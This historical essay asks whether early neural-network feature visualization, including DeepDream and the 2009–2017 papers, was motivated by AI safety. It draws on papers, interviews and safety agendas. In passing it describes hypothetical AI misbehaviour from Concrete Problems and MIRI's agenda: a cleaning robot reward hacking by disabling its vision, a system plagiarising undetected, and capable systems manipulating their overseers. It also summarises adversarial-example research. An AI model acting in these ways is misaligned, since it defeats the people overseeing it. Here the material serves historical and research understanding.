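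Researchers sometimes switch off parts of a network to learn what those parts do. Klingemann's method was similar, though he wanted interesting pictures. Scientific work also drew on artistic work. In February 2016 Mike Tyka published a post on making clearer pictures of categories with bilateral filters, which smooth an image while preserving its edges. The survey of feature visualization by Nguyen and colleagues cites the post alongside academic papers.

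Google encouraged the artists. *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (Tyka, 2016) announced an exhibition of 29 works at the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts in San Francisco on 26 February, with a public symposium the next day. In Gray Area's *DeepDream Art and Machine Learning Symposium 2016 recap*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led a machine intelligence group at Google, called the show the first event of a new programme, Artists and Machine Intelligence. Tyka was one of the programme's founders.

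The foundation's director, Josette Melchor, said in *Inside Google's First DeepDream Art Show* that the preparations had taken six months. They must therefore have begun around August 2015, which means Google was already investing in DeepDream as art about two months after the first post.

The auction raised nearly $98,000 for the foundation, or about $3,400 per work. Artnet News' *Google's 'Inceptionism' Art Sells Big at San Francisco Auction* credits eleven Google engineers and artists with running the process. Brueck's (2016) *Google's Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists* emphasizes the machines more and jokingly calls them "painters".

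The most expensive work, at $8,000, was a print by Memo Akten, almost two metres wide. He took a satellite view of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and used DeepDream to fill it with eyes. In *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), his text about the work, Akten wrote that the money behind deep learning came from "the purveyors of mass surveillance", by which he meant internet companies and governments. This was a more direct warning about AI than anything in Google's two posts, but it was about what powerful organizations would deliberately do with the technology, not about systems behaving in ways their makers didn't intend.

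### Whether the origins were artistic

Feature visualization began as academic research, with the introduction of activation maximization six years before DeepDream. An artistic origin is more plausible for DeepDream itself, which most people encountered as art, but whether it had one depends mostly on Mordvintsev.

He told Bailey, "It all started as research for me." Kate Vass Galerie agrees that he saw the images as by-products and did not consider himself an artist then, even though a gallery has good reason to present its artist as one from the beginning. He also told Bailey that while DeepDream was spreading that summer, he probably should have been out talking about it, but was more interested in going deeper into the research. He added that after three years he still couldn't say he understood how it worked.

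However, he had artistic interests before he came to the subject. When he was about six, his father brought home a computer and books of short programs, many of which drew geometric patterns on an old television. He later became interested in the demoscene, a community of programmers who compete to create striking sound and images with very small programs, and showed a piece of his own at a festival in Helsinki in 2009. In *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, Bauman (2025) asked him how he separated showing what a technology can do from expressing himself. He answered, "I never distinguished the two. I was doing my thing."

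This makes the remark to Bailey less decisive than it sounds, because someone who doesn't separate research from self-expression may call the same evening's work either one, depending on who is asking. But Mordvintsev had spent months on experiments about how networks work, and the images surprised him, so his later answer doesn't show that DeepDream was an art project he afterwards described as science.

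DeepDream gained part of its reputation as art later. Mordvintsev began calling himself an artist after 2017, when his wife, Iana, encouraged him to make more work with DeepDream. His gallery first exhibited one of the May 2015 images in 2019 and did not offer his early pieces for sale until 2024.

The change was less clear-cut than that, because Verse also lists one series of artworks he made in July 2015 and another from that November. By then he had seen how the public responded to DeepDream. Art was a very early result of the work, and within weeks it was also one of the reasons to continue.

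Other people did start from artistic questions. In the spring of 2015, before Google's post, the artists Adam Harvey and Trevor Paglen and the technologist Mike Krieger got a computer vision system to produce its typical "goldfish", which looked like an orange blur. Rhizome, the digital art organization that hosted their project, said they were less interested in checking the system's accuracy than in understanding how such systems might alter visual culture. Their project was separate from Mordvintsev's work, and there is no sign that his work came out of it.

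Tyka is the one member of the Google team who was clearly making art before DeepDream. He had been making sculptures since 2009, while his job at Google involved mapping the neurons of flies and mice. In *Synthetic Neuron Creation* (Jankevics, 2021), Tyka recalls that as a child he showed his father the animations he had programmed. His father said they were cool, but asked what they were good for. Tyka said he hadn't realized at the time that they were art, and that he was "just exploring an interesting system".

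### What Mordvintsev and Tyka did next

Neither man's later career suggests that he was privately worried about advanced AI. Mordvintsev continued to work on visualization for some years, including the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, and then turned to artificial life, the study of simple rules that produce lifelike behaviour. He dismissed the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of system that many safety researchers worry about, telling Bauman that humans do not have general intelligence themselves, "So the whole AGI is a myth."

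Tyka made art about the harm that AI was already doing. For *Portraits of Imaginary People* (2017), he generated faces of people who do not exist, with the fake accounts of the 2016 American election in mind. *Us and Them* (2018) combined such faces with machine-written political tweets from a row of printers. He told Jankevics that worrying about AI taking over the world one day "distracts" people from present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

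Mordvintsev and Tyka said these things years after 2015, so they may have thought differently when they wrote the blog post. But if either had worked on DeepDream because he feared advanced AI, he would have had to lose that fear just as it was becoming more common among researchers. A simpler explanation is that Mordvintsev wanted to know how networks worked and that Tyka also wanted to see what he could make with them. Tyka's later art shows concern about harms from AI, some of which fall under the broad definition of AI safety. But he is not known to have connected this concern with his reasons for joining the project in 2015.

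## What the visualization papers of 2009 to 2017 said they were for

Only one of the eight main academic papers on feature visualization from 2009 to 2017 mentions safety, and only as a possible consequence of the results, not a reason for the work. In the other seven, researchers mostly wrote that they wanted to understand what neural networks learn. Several also expected this understanding to lead to better networks.

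### Finding out what networks learn

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization because researchers could compare networks by their test scores but had few ways to compare what the deeper layers had learned. They tried it alongside two other methods, on two kinds of network. One network's first layer looked like a bad model of natural images, and they might have dismissed the network for that. They changed their minds after seeing pictures of its second and third layers, and warned that "appearances can be deceiving".

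"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (2009) offered pictures of what individual units respond to as a way to help researchers understand "how and why deep architectures work". It compared this approach with the study of single neurons in the brain, which it described as having similar limits, and proposed comparing deep layers with the visual cortex next. The method was still fragile, because different starting points led to the same picture for patches 12 pixels wide but not for patches 20 pixels wide. The report does not discuss accidents, which would have been an odd topic for networks this small.

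Five years later, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, complained that people still designed image representations largely by trial and error, without a good understanding of their properties. Their method starts from the activations that a photograph produces in one layer and searches for other images that produce nearly the same activations. Any difference between those images and the photograph is something the layer's activations don't capture. For a picture of a flamingo, the images reconstructed from the deepest layers showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes.

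They also tested the method on HOG, an older way of describing a picture by the directions of its edges. Their average reconstruction error was 28%, against 66% for the closest existing tool. The error measures how well the method recovers information, and they did not propose any particular use for that information.

### Building better classifiers

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus called the lack of insight into how networks work "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint. They also gave a practical reason for seeking that insight: without it, the development of better models was reduced to trial and error.

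The technique in "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" starts from a photograph instead of creating an image from scratch. It runs the photograph through the network, keeps one activation in a layer, and sets the others in that layer to zero. It then works backwards to the pixels to show which pattern in the photograph caused the activation. Zeiler and Fergus used it to examine AlexNet, which had set a record on ImageNet in 2012. The first layer responded mainly to very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained artifacts because the first sampled the image only at every fourth pixel.

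Zeiler and Fergus narrowed the first layer's filters from 11 pixels to 7 and applied them at every second pixel instead of every fourth. On the 50,000 validation images, the share for which the right label was not among the network's five best guesses fell from the 18.2% reported for AlexNet to 16.5%, or about 850 fewer errors. The visualizations may not account for all of the improvement, since the new network also had denser connections in three later layers. But the benefit was concrete, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* cited it as its example of how understanding networks can improve them.

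Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs to see which parts the classifier depended on. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the classifier's label changed to "tennis ball". They wanted to know whether the network recognized objects or relied on their surroundings, which is close to the problem Google later illustrated with dumbbells. They concluded that it located the objects. They treated this as a question about how the classifier works and did not discuss what harm a wrong answer might do.

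Simonyan and colleagues found a different practical use. They calculated how strongly each pixel in a photograph affects a category's score. The most influential pixels tend to lie on the object, so a map of them shows roughly where it is, even if no positions were marked in the training pictures. They entered this method in a 2013 contest for locating objects and had an error of 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%. This was still better than their 2012 entry, which had an error of 50.0% despite learning from marked positions.

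### Failures as puzzles

Some of this research uncovered serious weaknesses in neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues also used optimization to adjust pixels, but they looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture. In every network they studied, they found a hardly visible change that did this for each picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich".

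In a comparison using handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of them correctly after random noise had made them hard for people to read. Much smaller changes, chosen by optimization, made it misclassify every digit.

Szegedy and colleagues presented this as a puzzle about generalization, although it is easy to read now as a warning about relying on neural networks. They asked how a network that generalizes well, meaning that it handles pictures it has not seen before, can be confused by pictures that look the same as ordinary ones. They also trained on the altered pictures, which brought one small digit network's error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional method they mentioned. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that this confusion arises because networks behave too much like linear functions,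 and they again used the examples to reduce test error. Their abstract does not mention attackers or accidents.

Szegedy and colleagues were also sceptical about visualizing single neurons. They found that the photographs that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons had as much in common with each other as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. They wrote that inspecting single units had so far had "relatively little utility" beyond confirming some intuitions, and cited Erhan's 2009 report and Zeiler and Fergus among their examples. Erhan and Fergus both co-wrote this criticism, Fergus only a month after reporting the improvement to AlexNet. Researchers with these doubts are unlikely to have been developing the method as a protection against dangerous AI.

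### The paper that mentions driverless cars

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that are unrecognizable to people but that a network labels with high confidence. Their program randomly changed a population of images and kept the versions that raised the network's confidence in some category. A network trained to recognize digits soon classified images that looked like static as digits with 99.99% confidence.

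Fooling the network was harder with ImageNet categories. When the program altered pixels one by one, the network's median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although it reached 99% for 45 categories. When the program used regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence in real photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

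They tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with the fooling images as an extra category. This helped the ImageNet network, whose median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%, but new images could still fool the digit network after 15 rounds of retraining.

In their discussion, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that someone could use such images to defeat a face-recognition security camera or to mislead a search engine about the subject of a web page. They added that companies were starting to use neural networks in "safety-critical" products such as driverless cars, which raised "the possibility of costly exploits".

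These are real concerns about harm, but they are about people deliberately exploiting a weakness, which some definitions treat as security rather than safety. They also concern products of the time, not more capable future systems. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they had hoped for recognizable images, so these concerns were not the reason for the experiments. In the same discussion they reported that the University of Wyoming Art Museum had accepted some of the images in a selective competition, which was not the reason either.

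### "Fascinating basic science"

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune wrote several more papers on visualization. They submitted one of these, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, with two co-authors on 22 June 2015, four days after Google's first post about DeepDream. They called understanding what networks learn "interesting in its own right" and a way to improve models. They also wanted to help newcomers, who could download a ready-made network with no idea why it worked, and experts who needed to debug one.

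They did not repeat the warning about driverless cars, even though they had noticed another weakness. They expected the network's probabilities to stay low and steady when their webcam showed nothing from its 1,000 categories. Instead, the probabilities fluctuated, often in response to camera noise alone. This would be a worrying fault in a driverless car, but they listed it among the "surprising intuitions" they had gained from their tool.

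*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) called the study of networks' inner workings "fascinating basic science" and compared the reasons for it with those for studying the human brain. It added that this work would help researchers improve networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) also aimed to understand networks better. The three researchers similarly told the chip company NVIDIA in an interview that they were investigating how networks "perform the amazing feats that they do". Academic reviewers had no say over that interview, so the group cannot have emphasized understanding only to suit them.

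A few researchers did discuss effects on society. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, 2016) argued that neural networks were harder to adopt in industry, government and healthcare because they were difficult to understand. Visualization could reveal a network's weaknesses, which might well prevent harm in a hospital. But Zintgraf listed the benefits as improving networks and "accelerating their adoption in society", and some people who worry about AI would rather slow adoption.

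### The stated reasons compared

| Paper | Year and venue | Stated reasons | Safety, security or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | 2009, technical report, also at a machine-learning workshop | To compare networks and understand how and why they work | None |
| Zeiler and Fergus | 2013, preprint | Scientific understanding and better classifiers | None |
| Simonyan and colleagues | 2013, preprint, then a 2014 machine-learning workshop | To see what a classifier has learned about appearance, and to locate objects | None |
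| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013, preprint | To report and explain surprising properties, and to improve generalization | None |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 2014, preprint, then the 2015 computer-vision conference CVPR | To find out what information each layer keeps | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2014, preprint, then CVPR 2015 | To compare computer vision with human vision | Deliberate attacks on security cameras, search engines and driverless cars |
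| *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* | 2015, machine-learning workshop | Understanding for its own sake, better models, and help for newcomers and experts | None |
| *Feature Visualization* | 2017, *Distill* | To make networks interpretable and improve the technique | No mention of safety or security; "risk" only of misleading correlations |

The researchers' funding did not come from AI safety programmes either. Simonyan and colleagues had a European Research Council grant and a graphics processor donated by NVIDIA. Zeiler and Fergus thanked the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation, and Yosinski had a NASA fellowship in space technology.

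Most of these papers fit the definition of basic research, and several fit what Stokes called use-inspired basic research, which he associated with Pasteur. But the intended use was usually to make networks more accurate, and the researchers did not present accuracy as a way to prevent harm.

### The 2017 article

*Feature Visualization*, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in November 2017, matters most here because Olah later became the best-known advocate of interpretability as safety research. It begins with a "growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans" and says the field formed "in response to these concerns". It does not explain whose concerns these were or why networks needed to be interpretable, so a doctor, a regulator, an engineer with a faulty classifier and a researcher worried about advanced AI could all have agreed with that opening.

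The article does not contain the words "safety" or "security." "Risk" appears once, in a diagram of ways to constrain the image, where it refers to the chance that a more realistic picture will contain misleading correlations. One heading uses "enemy" to mean high-frequency noise.

Most of "Feature Visualization" (2017) is about how to get the method to work. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered their biggest technical contribution to be a different way of representing the image during optimization, which gave better pictures faster. Their list of remaining problems includes how neurons interact and which units are most meaningful. They predicted that feature visualization would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, but that it would "empower humans to understand these systems" when combined with other tools. Understanding is the goal in the article, which does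 not discuss the later idea of using interpretability to keep control of AI systems.

Some of the content would suit a safety argument. In its first picture, one neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. More varied pictures suggested that it mostly detected the texture of fur, and a search through real photographs supported this by finding a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suggested that relying on existing photographs might help less in understanding how a model will behave on different data. Someone who wants to know how an AI system will act in an unfamiliar situation needs this kind of knowledge, but so does anyone who builds a classifier.

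The acknowledgements thank Dario Amodei, who had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Olah and others the year before. This shows that Olah was in contact with a prominent safety researcher while he worked on the article, but little else. Amodei is one of 17 people thanked together for their "comments, thoughts and support", and we don't know what he contributed. The same list includes Mike Tyka and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had promoted DeepDream as art, so a name on it is weak evidence of the article's purpose.

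Google announced *Feature Visualization* on the day it appeared, with the question "Have you ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks?" Google wrote that it hoped other researchers would apply the techniques, and it did not mention safety either. Anonymous reviewers can't have caused this omission, but a company has its own reasons not to discuss the dangers of its technology.

### What the silence shows

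None of these eight papers presents feature visualization as a way to make advanced AI safer. The papers are much weaker evidence of the researchers' motives than of their stated purposes.

How much weaker depends on how often researchers with a safety motive would leave it out. Suppose that, before reading a paper, we think there is an even chance that its author had such a motive, and that 99% of authors without one would not mention safety. If s is the share of authors with the motive who would also not mention it, then the chance of a motive after we find no mention is:

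s / (s + 0.99)

If 90% of authors with a safety motive would leave it out of their papers, a paper's silence lowers the chance that its authors had that motive only from 50% to 48%. If 30% would, the chance falls to 23%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real share, but they show that silence is weak evidence when almost everyone is silent.

The share may well have been high, because a technical paper has limited space and reviewers judge it mainly on its method and results. A remark about the distant dangers of AI would have added nothing to either.

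However, machine-learning and computer-vision papers could discuss some risks. A leading conference accepted a paper in which Nguyen and colleagues discussed attacks on cameras and cars. If Zeiler and Fergus or Mahendran and Vedaldi had been mainly worried about accidents with existing products, they could probably have said so, and their silence is some evidence that they weren't. It is weaker evidence about whether they feared advanced AI, because none of the eight papers discusses such fears, so we can't tell how reviewers would have reacted.

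It is harder to attribute the 2017 article's omission of safety to the venue. Olah had co-founded *Distill* and, according to the article's list of contributions, drafted most of the text. He still had to satisfy three anonymous reviewers, and Ian Goodfellow handled the review, presumably because Olah could not oversee the review of his own work. But Olah had more influence over this journal than most authors have over a conference, and the article's opening, about why networks need to be interpretable, was an obvious place to mention safety.

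*Feature Visualization* does not mention AI safety, but its main writer, Chris Olah, had already put his name on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He may have thought that people who wanted to improve their visualizations did not need to read about safety. A paper's silence on the subject is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its writers cared about it. Olah's interest in safety still doesn't tell us whether it was why he worked on feature visualization, since he could have pursued the two subjects for separate reasons.

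## Which researchers had safety motives before 2018, and how we know

Of the people who made the early feature visualizations, only Chris Olah is known to have worked publicly on AI safety before 2018. He co-wrote a prominent paper on the subject in June 2016, a year after DeepDream and more than a year before *Feature Visualization*. His accounts of his own motives date from 2019 and 2021, when he was talking to people who cared about AI safety, so they need more caution than the documents from 2016.

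### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Olah and four co-authors wanted to turn worries about AI into questions that machine-learning researchers could test. Amodei and Olah, both then at Google Brain, contributed equally, and their co-authors included Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley. The group wrote about accidents, not deliberate misuse. They thought researchers could discuss accidents without talking about superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives, and that such talk often led to needless speculation.

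They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: if the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check everything the robot throws away, so it has to learn what matters to people from occasional checks.
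- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that work in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

None of these problems is about understanding what happens inside a network. That topic appears near the end of the paper as "transparency", in a list headed "Related Problems in Safety", alongside privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. The transparency entry consists of one question, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", and four references.

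All four references are to visualization research. They are *Inceptionism*, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, the 2016 paper in which Nguyen and others introduced the generator method, and *Visualizing Representations*, an essay Olah posted on his website in January 2015. Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four.

The best evidence from the time is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper that Olah co-wrote and that listed DeepDream under a safety heading. It shows that he had made the connection to safety before he finished *Feature Visualization* in 2017. But the paper came a year after DeepDream, and being cited in it is weak evidence of why anyone did the work. Under "policy", for example, it cites a study of how many jobs in OECD countries could be automated, and that citation doesn't show that the economists behind the study were doing AI safety research.

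A visualization researcher helped write a safety agenda that left visualization out of its main problems. This may be because the six authors were looking for problems that were ready for experiments and were most worried about systems that act in the world. They wrote that systems that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm, and an image classifier is even less threatening.

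Olah may also have thought the method was not ready. He wrote in 2019 that he had needed about two more years after DeepDream to work out how to use it as a scientific tool, which would put him about halfway through that work in June 2016.

The paper also contains a small clue about who had written on safety earlier. Amodei and colleagues mention that it was partly inspired by informal pieces on safety that two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, had already published. Steinhardt's appeared on 24 June 2015, six days after *Inceptionism*. The only earlier works by Olah that the paper cites are the two on visualization. He may have been thinking about safety in 2015 without writing about it, but the paper contains no evidence that he was.

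### The announcement on Google's blog

Google announced the paper on 22 June 2016, on the research blog where *Inceptionism* had appeared. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He was therefore concerned about more capable AI as well as the products of the time. He listed the five problems again, without mentioning transparency or interpretability.

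Google had already let Olah discuss the risks of future AI on its blog when it announced *Feature Visualization* in 2017 without mentioning safety. His post therefore makes company caution a less convincing explanation for why the later visualization work left it out. The post was reassuring in tone and began by predicting that AI would be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial", but the 2017 announcement could have included a similarly reassuring sentence about safety.

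Olah seems more likely to have kept safety and visualization apart, as he did in 2016, when he wrote about accidents and mentioned visualization only in a list.

People in AI safety knew of Olah. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, published its own research agenda a month after *Concrete Problems*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), called *Concrete Problems* an agenda "spearheaded by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah". Olah was known there for his work on accidents, which MIRI did not connect with his pictures of neurons.

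### An argument that was already available

The idea that people need to see inside AI systems to keep them safe is older than DeepDream. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, summarized it in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013). Testing a system from the outside can give some confidence that it will behave as intended, and being able to inspect how it works gives people more ways to check. He quoted the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who had argued in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" if people wanted to keep control of them.

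Muehlhauser thought that reliability mattered especially for artificial general intelligence. If the common view was right, he wrote, people who wanted future AI to be safe could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods easier to understand. Feature visualization is one of those techniques.

In a short notice with the same title, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, Muehlhauser said he wanted to start a discussion about which parts of the view were wrong or did not apply well to AGI. One of his open questions was how much a system's transparency depends on the quality of the interface people use to inspect it. Olah and his colleagues later spent years building such interfaces, though there is no sign that they got the idea from him.

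The MIRI post mentions activation maximization, so a safety organization had noticed the method before it was famous. In a footnote, Muehlhauser cited 2011 lecture notes by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested finding the inputs that most strongly activate particular nodes to get a sense of what a network has learned. The post appeared four months before Simonyan and colleagues published their pictures of ImageNet categories and almost two years before DeepDream.

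But it was only a footnote to a passage about a different approach, extracting readable rules from a network. The post was mostly discouraging about neural networks. Muehlhauser quoted several engineers who considered them too opaque for dangerous jobs, and described logic-based systems as more transparent. Someone convinced by the post might have avoided neural networks altogether instead of making pictures of their neurons.

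Muehlhauser thanked Steinhardt and Christiano for their comments on the post, so two of Olah's future co-authors knew this argument in 2013. Olah could have heard it from them, or from Amodei, before he worked on DeepDream, but nobody is known to have said that he did.

### Pictures as a tool for overseers

MIRI's July 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., 2016), gave visualization a clearer role than *Concrete Problems* had. One of the eight problems it described was informed oversight. For example, a system rewarded for writing good novels might copy an existing book and reword it. Even a person much more intelligent than the system could fail to notice, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

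Taylor and colleagues suggested that a more transparent system would help, since an overseer could examine its internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision. They cited work by Simonyan and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, and Mahendran and Vedaldi, along with the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues on adversarial examples, as "preliminary techniques" for understanding and visualizing what networks learn. They also warned that existing work had not dealt with highly capable systems that might manipulate their overseers.

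The cited researchers had not described their work as safety research. The citations are good evidence that safety researchers saw a use for the visualizations by 2016, but they are no evidence of why the Oxford and New York teams made them.

Taylor and colleagues also made the connection to powerful AI that Google's dumbbell example lacked. They retold a well-known parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. They used the story to explain why an advanced system might misinterpret what people want if the examples people give it fit more than one interpretation. But the remedy they had in mind was a system that detects the ambiguity and asks a person, and they did not suggest using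 pictures of neurons to find the fault.

Both agendas treated something close to activation maximization as a danger. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples, then makes the object it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver. The result could be a bizarre object that no one would want, for much the same reason that maximizing the "bell pepper" score can produce static. Amodei and colleagues similarly worried that a robot whose reward comes from a neural network might find situations that the network scores far too highly.

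In feature visualization, a researcher searches for inputs that strongly activate part of a network, to learn how the network works. AI safety scenarios involve a similar search, but an AI system runs it in pursuit of a goal, and people have to live with the result. Researchers in both areas cited the work on adversarial examples when discussing this kind of search. Olah knew both subjects, so he could easily have seen how closely they were related.

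### What Olah has said since

Olah knew people who would become important in AI safety well before he visualized any neurons. In his 2021 podcast interview, he recalled being friends with Amodei when Amodei was a graduate student giving a large part of his stipend to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Through Amodei, he had dinner in 2012 or 2013 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

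Olah's account does not support a link between that dinner and DeepDream. He spent the evening explaining his plans for 3D printers, which he hoped might help to end scarcity, and Karnofsky was unimpressed. When the interviewer asked whether Karnofsky had encouraged him to go into machine learning, Olah said no, and that he had become excited about it separately and for other reasons.

His reason was that neural networks could do things nobody knew how to write a program to do, and nobody knew what was going on inside them. "That question just really hooked me," he said. He had learned about neural networks at a seminar series in Toronto run by Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on them.

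He also remembered trying to talk to colleagues at Google Brain about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and thought he had only confused them. This suggests he wanted his work to help people, but it is weaker evidence that he was concerned about AI, because the movement was also about global poverty and animal welfare. He didn't say when these conversations happened, though he was describing his early years there.

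His most quoted remark on the subject is from a 2019 online discussion, where he wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He was explaining why he kept trying to understand neural networks when other people had found it too hard, and by "optimism" he meant confidence that the research would succeed. He was not comparing beauty with safety, although out of context the remark sounds like an admission that he did not work on interpretability for the sake of safety.

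Olah added that he had been obsessed with the inside of neural networks for almost seven years (since about 2012) and that he found the partial answers beautiful. He seems to have been willing to continue even if the research was unlikely to work, whereas someone who studied networks only to prevent a disaster would care a great deal about its chances.

In a 2021 interview, he said he cared about understanding networks both for safety reasons and because they were such a strange fact about the world. Later in the interview, he said researchers can find neglected work by caring about something most people don't, such as safety, or by having an insight most people don't share. He said the second was a large part of what he was doing, because he was betting that people could understand neural networks with enough effort.

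He said he moved from Google to OpenAI in 2018 to build a group around his own approach to interpretability and to share its research with the public while it was in progress. He and his managers agreed that Google was probably not the best place for that. His explanation doesn't present the move as a decision made for safety, though it might look like one.

### How far to trust the recollections

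Olah made the 2019 remark on a forum for people who work on AI safety. The 2021 interview was for 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers and is particularly concerned about AI. He told both audiences that he had been curious and the pictures had been exciting, although they would have liked to hear that fear of advanced AI had led him to DeepDream.

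People are usually more believable when what they say doesn't suit them. Olah risked little here, because scientists admire curiosity and his audience was unlikely to think less of him for it. But when the interviewer asked about Karnofsky's influence, he could easily have given a vague answer and let listeners assume that safety had been part of his plan from the beginning.

Olah could have been honest and still misremembered, and he was unsure even of the year of the dinner. But by 2019 he had spent years among people who worked on safety, so any change in his memory should have made him overstate his early concern about safety. His account of the early years hardly mentions it, which makes it easier to believe that curiosity motivated him.

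The safety half of his 2021 answer is more open to doubt, because it was what his audience wanted to hear and he was talking about his work in general. But the documents from 2016 show that he was concerned about the safety of future AI systems five years before the interview. *Concrete Problems* also thanks Karnofsky for helpful discussions in its acknowledgements, which confirms that the two men were in contact by then.

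There is very little evidence of a safety motive for DeepDream. Olah may well have been thinking about safety in the summer of 2015, since people rarely help lead a project like *Concrete Problems* without having thought about the subject for a while. But no statement from that summer confirms this, and his own recollections of that time are about mystery and excitement.

The case is stronger for *Feature Visualization*. By 2017 Olah cared about safety, and he had publicly listed visualization as a related topic. It is reasonable to think safety was one of his reasons for continuing. It is harder to show that this motive changed what he did, because he had been trying to understand neural networks since about 2012 and would probably have continued anyway.

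### The other researchers

The record for everyone else is much shorter:

| Researchers | Dated statement about AI safety before 2018 | Other evidence about their motives |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Mordvintsev | None known | He wanted to know how networks work, and later called AGI a myth |
| Mike Tyka | None known | He was already an artist, and later objected to the focus on an AI takeover |
| Ludwig Schubert | None known | He was working with Olah at OpenAI by 2020 |
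| Shan Carter | None known | Olah credited him in 2019 with influencing an idea about safe uses of AI |
| Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune | A 2014 warning about attacks on products such as driverless cars | They called the study of networks "fascinating basic science" in 2016 |
| The Oxford and New York teams | None known | Their papers were about understanding networks and improving or using classifiers |

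The people listed as "none known" may still have been concerned about safety, since engineers who join a project started by someone else have little reason to publish their motives. Schubert's move to OpenAI is ambiguous for the same reason as Olah's. He may have gone because of safety or because he wanted to keep working with Olah on neural networks.

Some people close to this research had at least heard the arguments about safety by 2016. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that year, Amodei and colleagues thanked 20 people for discussions and comments, including Ian Goodfellow and Wojciech Zaremba, who had both worked on adversarial examples, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. We can't tell from the acknowledgements what any of them thought of those arguments.

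Olah's collaborators did not necessarily share his motives either. In the 2019 discussion he said that his thinking owed much to a group of researchers around *Distill*, but that not all of them would agree with his views, "especially as they relate to safety". One idea he traced to Carter and Nielsen was to use a trained AI system like a microscope, studying what it had learned about the world without letting it act there. Olah valued this partly because he thought a system that takes no actions would be less likely to cause accidents. But the idea would appeal just as much to someone who only wanted to know what the system had learned, and Carter is not known to have said which reason interested him.

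## Where and when the safety case was first made in public

On 6 March 2018, the researchers who made the early pictures published their first argument that feature visualization could make AI safer. It takes up one paragraph near the end of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which appeared in *Distill* while Chris Olah still worked at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed visualization as a related topic in 2016 but did not explain how pictures of neurons would help.

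### A paragraph about human feedback

Olah and Satyanarayan opened with three reasons for explaining a network's decisions: to build confidence about how it will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and "for scientific curiosity". Most of the article is about displays for looking inside GoogLeNet. One pairs each neuron's activation with a picture of what the neuron responds to, so a viewer sees a floppy ear instead of just a number.

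Another display estimates how much each neuron contributed to the final answer. It multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. For example, if a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4 and the "Labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of activation, the detector's estimated contribution is 2.

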